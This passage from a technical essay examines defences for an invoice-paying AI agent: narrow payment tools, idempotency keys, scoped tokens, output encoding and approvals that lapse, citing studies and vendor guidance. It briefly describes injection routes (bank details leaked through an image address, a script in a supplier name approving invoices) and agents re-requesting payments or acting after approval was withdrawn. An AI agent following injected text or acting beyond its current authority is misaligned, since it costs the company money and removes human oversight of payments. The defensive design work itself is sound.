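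| A note contains an image address with bank details in it | Reduces the risk, if the agent can't read the details | Misses | Reduces the risk, by showing an image tag as text |
| The agent's token covers every payment the company can make | Reduces the risk, unless the agent finds another token | Misses | Misses |
| The agent selects an invoice from S-181 when the clerk meant S-118 | Misses | Misses | Misses |
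| The machine crashes after paying and before updating the records | Misses | Reduces the harm, because a restart doesn't pay again | Misses |

Sixteen of the 24 entries are misses, and only the image address meets two controls. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) recommend defence in depth, or redundant layers that still protect a system when one fails. The three controls are mostly not redundant in this way. If the bank ignores idempotency keys, neither a narrow token nor careful encoding prevents a double payment.

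A missing control can defeat one that works. Suppose the dashboard doesn't encode supplier names and runs a script hidden in one. The script runs in the clerk's browser with the clerk's login, so it could approve an invoice. The agent would then pay that invoice with a valid, narrowly scoped token.

None of the three controls catches the wrong invoice, but the company can still limit the loss. OpenAI suggests working out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the worst outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to decide. An agent that may pay 5,000 euros at a time and makes 40 payments a day could cost the company 200,000 euros before a clerk reviews the day's list. A daily limit below that amount would reduce the possible loss.

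### One narrow payment tool

Suppose the bank's connector offers a general tool, `send_payment`, which takes a payee, an account number, an amount and a memo. The company could replace it with this one:

```json
{"name": "pay_approved_invoice",
 "inputSchema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "invoice":    {"type": "string", "pattern": "^INV-[0-9]{4}$"},
     "instalment": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 12}},
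   "required": ["invoice", "instalment"],
   "additionalProperties": false}}
```

When the model calls it for instalment 1 of INV-2071, ordinary code does the rest.

1. It rejects the call if the arguments don't fit the schema.
2. It looks up the instalment with a parameterised query and confirms that a clerk has approved it, the goods have arrived and nobody has paid it.
3. It takes the account and the amount from the company's records and saves the key `pay/INV-2071/instalment-1/attempt-1`.
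4. It asks the issuer for a token that covers this payment only.
5. It sends the request with the token and the key. After a timeout it resends with the same key, and the model receives only the outcome: paid, refused or unresolved.

The typed arguments help with all three controls. They include no account number that text in an email could lead the model to change, and no memo that the model might reword on a retry. They contain only letters, digits and hyphens, which can't close a quotation or open an HTML tag.

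The fixed key stops approval of one instalment from turning into two payments, so it limits authority as well as preventing duplicates. The code builds the key from checked values, so it can go into a request header or a log line without adding a line break. The credential limits what the tool can pay, and an issuer that signs only one payment per instalment will refuse a request under a different key. The credential doesn't encode text, but it limits the damage if a program misreads a value.

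The supplier's name still reaches the dashboard through `post_note`, which needs its own encoding.

### What the narrow tool costs

Suppose `send_payment` made 10,000 payments a month: 9,400 invoice instalments, 300 refunds to customers, 200 deposits on orders with no invoice yet, and 100 other items such as fees and fines. If `pay_approved_invoice` handles the instalments and two similar tools handle refunds and deposits, the agent can make 9,900 of the payments, and a clerk makes the other 100, about five each working day. The company also needs a tool to check a payment's status, so it maintains four tools instead of one, each with a schema, a lookup rule and tests. The extra maintenance seems worthwhile at this volume, but it would not be for a company that makes 50 payments a month of 20 different kinds.

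Real tasks are less regular than these. *ToolFence* (2026) tests a system that sets rules for a task in advance and lets a reviewing model grant steps that the rules left out. With Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, removing those later grants cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed by an agent with no protection. Attacks succeeded only slightly more often with the grants (5.1%) than without them (4.8%).

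The wording of a refusal also affects whether the agent can finish its task safely. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) blocked unsafe actions in 100 attacked tasks and counted how many of the tasks the agent still finished safely. It finished 9 at first, 37 when the refusal included structured feedback, and 55 when it could replan around the stated reason. `pay_approved_invoice` should therefore report that the warehouse hasn't confirmed delivery, not just that the payment failed.

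### Checking a payment without permission to pay

Microsoft advises companies to use separate roles or tools for gathering evidence and for making changes. This is sensible, but a payment tool that has only the write role can't check whether a payment went through. Access to the bank's full list of payments would let it check, but would also expose every supplier's payments. A narrow `payment_status` tool, which takes an invoice and instalment number and returns a single status, avoids both problems.

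Software should keep permission to check whether a payment went through even after permission to make payments is revoked. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) gives the example of a refund that succeeds just before the response is lost. The user then loses permission to issue refunds. The software must not send the request again, but it still has to find out that the refund happened.

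The researchers tested four recovery policies in 14 scripted sequences of events with three kinds of payment provider. One kind recognises repeated keys, another only answers queries, and the third does neither. They ran all 168 combinations on two workflow systems, LangGraph and Temporal, and got identical results.

| Recovery policy | Runs that passed, of 42 | Completed correctly | Correctly refused | Left unresolved |
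|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with a new key under the old permission | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Check the current permission, then resend with a new key | 36 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Resend with the original key | 31 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Look up the earlier request and never resend | 42 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

The original key performed poorly for two reasons. In nine runs, the provider paid more than once because it didn't recognise repeated keys or had deleted the key. In six runs, some of them among those nine, the software resent a request after the user had lost permission.

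The lookup policy's perfect score calls for more caution because none of the sequences that Marla and Bhatnagar list includes a request that is lost before it reaches the provider. In that case, a policy of never resending leaves the customer unpaid. They also wrote the policies, the simulated provider and the checker. The test does show that permission and idempotency are separate requirements during recovery, because satisfying only one of them led to failures.

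### One approval and several attempts

A single-use approval can fail to prevent a double payment, and it can also block a safe retry. Suppose the bank cancels the approval token as soon as it has paid, and its response gets lost. The harness can safely resend the same request with the same key, but the bank rejects it because the token has been used, so the harness receives a refusal for a payment that went through.

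If the harness requests a new token instead, the company may pay twice. Xu and colleagues call this "semantic replay". For example, a user confirms a transfer of 500 dollars, the issuer creates a single-use token, and the bank pays. The acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. An issuer that records only cancelled tokens will sign a new one, and the payee receives 1,000 dollars even though each token was used only once.

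This gives agents many chances to use one approval twice. Xu and colleagues tested three families of models on 282 risky actions with unclear outcomes, and agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of the 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) raises the same concern about AP2, a protocol for agent payments, because retries and parallel calls undermine the assumption that software uses each authorisation exactly once.

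Their solution, CapLease, attaches the limit to the approval rather than the token. A database holds one record for each pair of action and confirmation, stating how many times the action may happen. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record. Just before the software sends the payment, it marks the record as prepared and fixes an idempotency key. After a crash, it resends the payment with that key, which counts as the same use. Two equal instalments remain possible because the clerk confirms each separately.

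The guarantee can be written as a chain of inequalities:

*payments* ≤ *uses admitted* ≤ *uses issued* ≤ *uses approved*

The database enforces the last two, but the first holds only if the bank honours the key. Xu and colleagues observed duplicates when the bank did not. They also found that an ordinary server-side table worked as well as their signed tokens, so a company can get this protection without adopting a new token format.

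The bank, or a proxy in front of it, can avoid the false refusal by checking things in the right order.

1. Identify the caller and look for the key. If the key is on record with the same account and amount, return the saved response.
2. If the key is new, require a token that is current, unused and valid for this exact payment.
3. Make the payment, save the key and mark the token as used in a single transaction.

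If the response is lost, a retry now gets the original response even though the token has been used. If the original request never arrived, the token is still unused and the payment goes ahead. If the clerk has since lost permission, a completed payment still shows as completed, but a new payment fails. A proxy must also pass the idempotency key on to the bank.

### Approvals that last too long

Reusable approvals reduce refusals but can apply where nobody intended. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, saves a permanent approval as a rule that matches the beginning of a command. The rule stays in force in later sessions and other projects, but the task and the reason for the approval are lost. Similarly, an accounts payable clerk who clicks "always allow payments to S-118" for one urgent invoice would also approve every later one.

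Even a one-time approval can be out of date when the payment happens. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about approvals in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval never covered. In five, the approval still applied after something changed, such as when someone rewrote a script that a user had already approved running. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, OpenClaw, so the collection is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

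Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice when an owner withdraws approval or changes a fact behind it. The instructions allowed the agent to act only while the approval and its conditions held. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks without valid authority, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. With a notice, the figures fell to one and zero. Notices evidently work well, but an approval can still lapse after the agent's last check.

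The paper therefore recommends that the service check authority in the same atomic step as the change. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, requires a single approval to meet every condition. Suppose a clerk approves version 7 of an invoice record, and someone then changes the account number, creating version 8. The treasurer approves version 8 but then withdraws the approval. If software checks separately for an approval still in force and for an approval of the current version, the clerk's approval passes the first check and the treasurer's passes the second, so the software pays a version of the invoice that nobody currently approves.

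When one service holds the approval and another holds the record, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact change. The reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the approval is withdrawn. If reservations last longer, fewer requests expire, but there is more time for a change to go through after its approval is withdrawn.

Strict approvals can also block harmless work. In every burst of 16 competing requests to change the same record, one succeeded and 15 failed, because the first change gave the record a new version and the other approvals were tied to the old one. Two instalments approved together could fail the same way. The remedy is to tie each approval to the facts it depends on, such as the account and the amount due, rather than to the version of the whole record. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, this allowed all nine harmless changes that a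 single counter for the whole service would have refused. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to changed instructions, so a user who moves one passenger's flight doesn't have to approve the other passenger's booking again.

Output encoding affects approvals because a clerk approves what the screen shows. One advisory in Santos-Grueiro's collection concerns Cursor, which displayed a command and then ran it with arguments the user hadn't seen. Markup in a supplier's name could similarly hide the account number on an approval page. Encoding too early interferes with the other two controls, because a permission check won't match `D&#x27;Arcy` with the name on file, and an idempotency key built from encoded text changes when the encoding does.

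### Tests of the controls in combination

No study appears to test all three controls together. Marla and Bhatnagar vary permissions and idempotency keys but leave out output encoding. Xu and colleagues use 282 scripted workflows to test a permission check and a record of use, separately and together. The table gives the share of cases in which each fault got through.

| Protection | Unauthorised first action | Changed arguments | New token for a used approval | Same token used twice |
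|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Record of use only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11% | 17% | 100% | 100% |

These figures mostly confirm that each mechanism does what its design implies, and Progent was not designed to count uses. The combination also depends on accurate tool descriptions. When the researchers wrongly marked state-changing tools as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 test cases became unsafe. Zhang, Su and colleagues combine limited data access with schema checks on an agent's messages, but they measure completed tasks and successful attacks, not repeated actions. None of these tests would detect a script that runs on a dashboard and approves its own invoice.

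### What current guidance asks for

Official and commercial guidance covers permissions thoroughly, but idempotency and output encoding unevenly. The AWS advice comes from the idempotency page and *Design principles* in its guide to agents.

| Guidance | Minimal permissions | Idempotency | Output encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Minimum privileges for each agent, with credentials for one session | Fixed keys, a check before each action, and keys passed to outside services | Filters on outputs |
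| OpenAI | Short-lived credentials for one task and one service | Replay protection and limits on repeated actions, each in a phrase | Nothing |
| Microsoft | Roles for single tasks, with temporary increases | Nothing, though it recommends practising rollback | Nothing |
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues (OWASP's agentic list) | Entries on tool misuse and on identity and privilege | No entry of its own | Partly, through an entry on unexpected code execution |

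AWS rates the risk of omitting idempotency as high. OpenAI's guide mentions replay protection only under stolen or excessive authority, which suggests the protection is meant for attacks rather than dropped connections. A company that followed only OpenAI's guide could build an agent with well-managed credentials that still makes the same payment twice after a timeout.

AWS and Microsoft also give advice that conflicts when a permission changes before a retry. AWS tells developers to return the saved result if an operation has already succeeded. Microsoft says every downstream service should check the caller's role and scope again on each call. If a clerk loses permission after a payment goes through, a service that follows Microsoft's rule literally would reject the harness's retry without reporting that the payment had succeeded. Separate permissions for making a payment and for checking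 its status would satisfy both rules.

A filter for harmful text would let `D'Arcy & Fils <Lyon>` through unencoded, so the filters that AWS recommends cannot replace encoding. OWASP asks for encoding in its separate list for language-model applications. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* includes "output validation" among that list's remedies, but this term is looser, and developers could easily take it to mean a filter.

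Guidance differs most on how much an agent should do alone. AWS requires human approval for critical actions. OpenAI's checklist requires an independent check before an agent sends funds, but its invoice example lets routine payments proceed, so a software check against the purchase order presumably meets the requirement. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) is stricter, advising organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. Paying suppliers is not a low-risk task, so a company that followed this advice would let the agent match invoices and prepare payments but have a clerk release the money. OpenAI also lists work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including its AI Agent Standards Initiative, among the frameworks that now need extending to agents.
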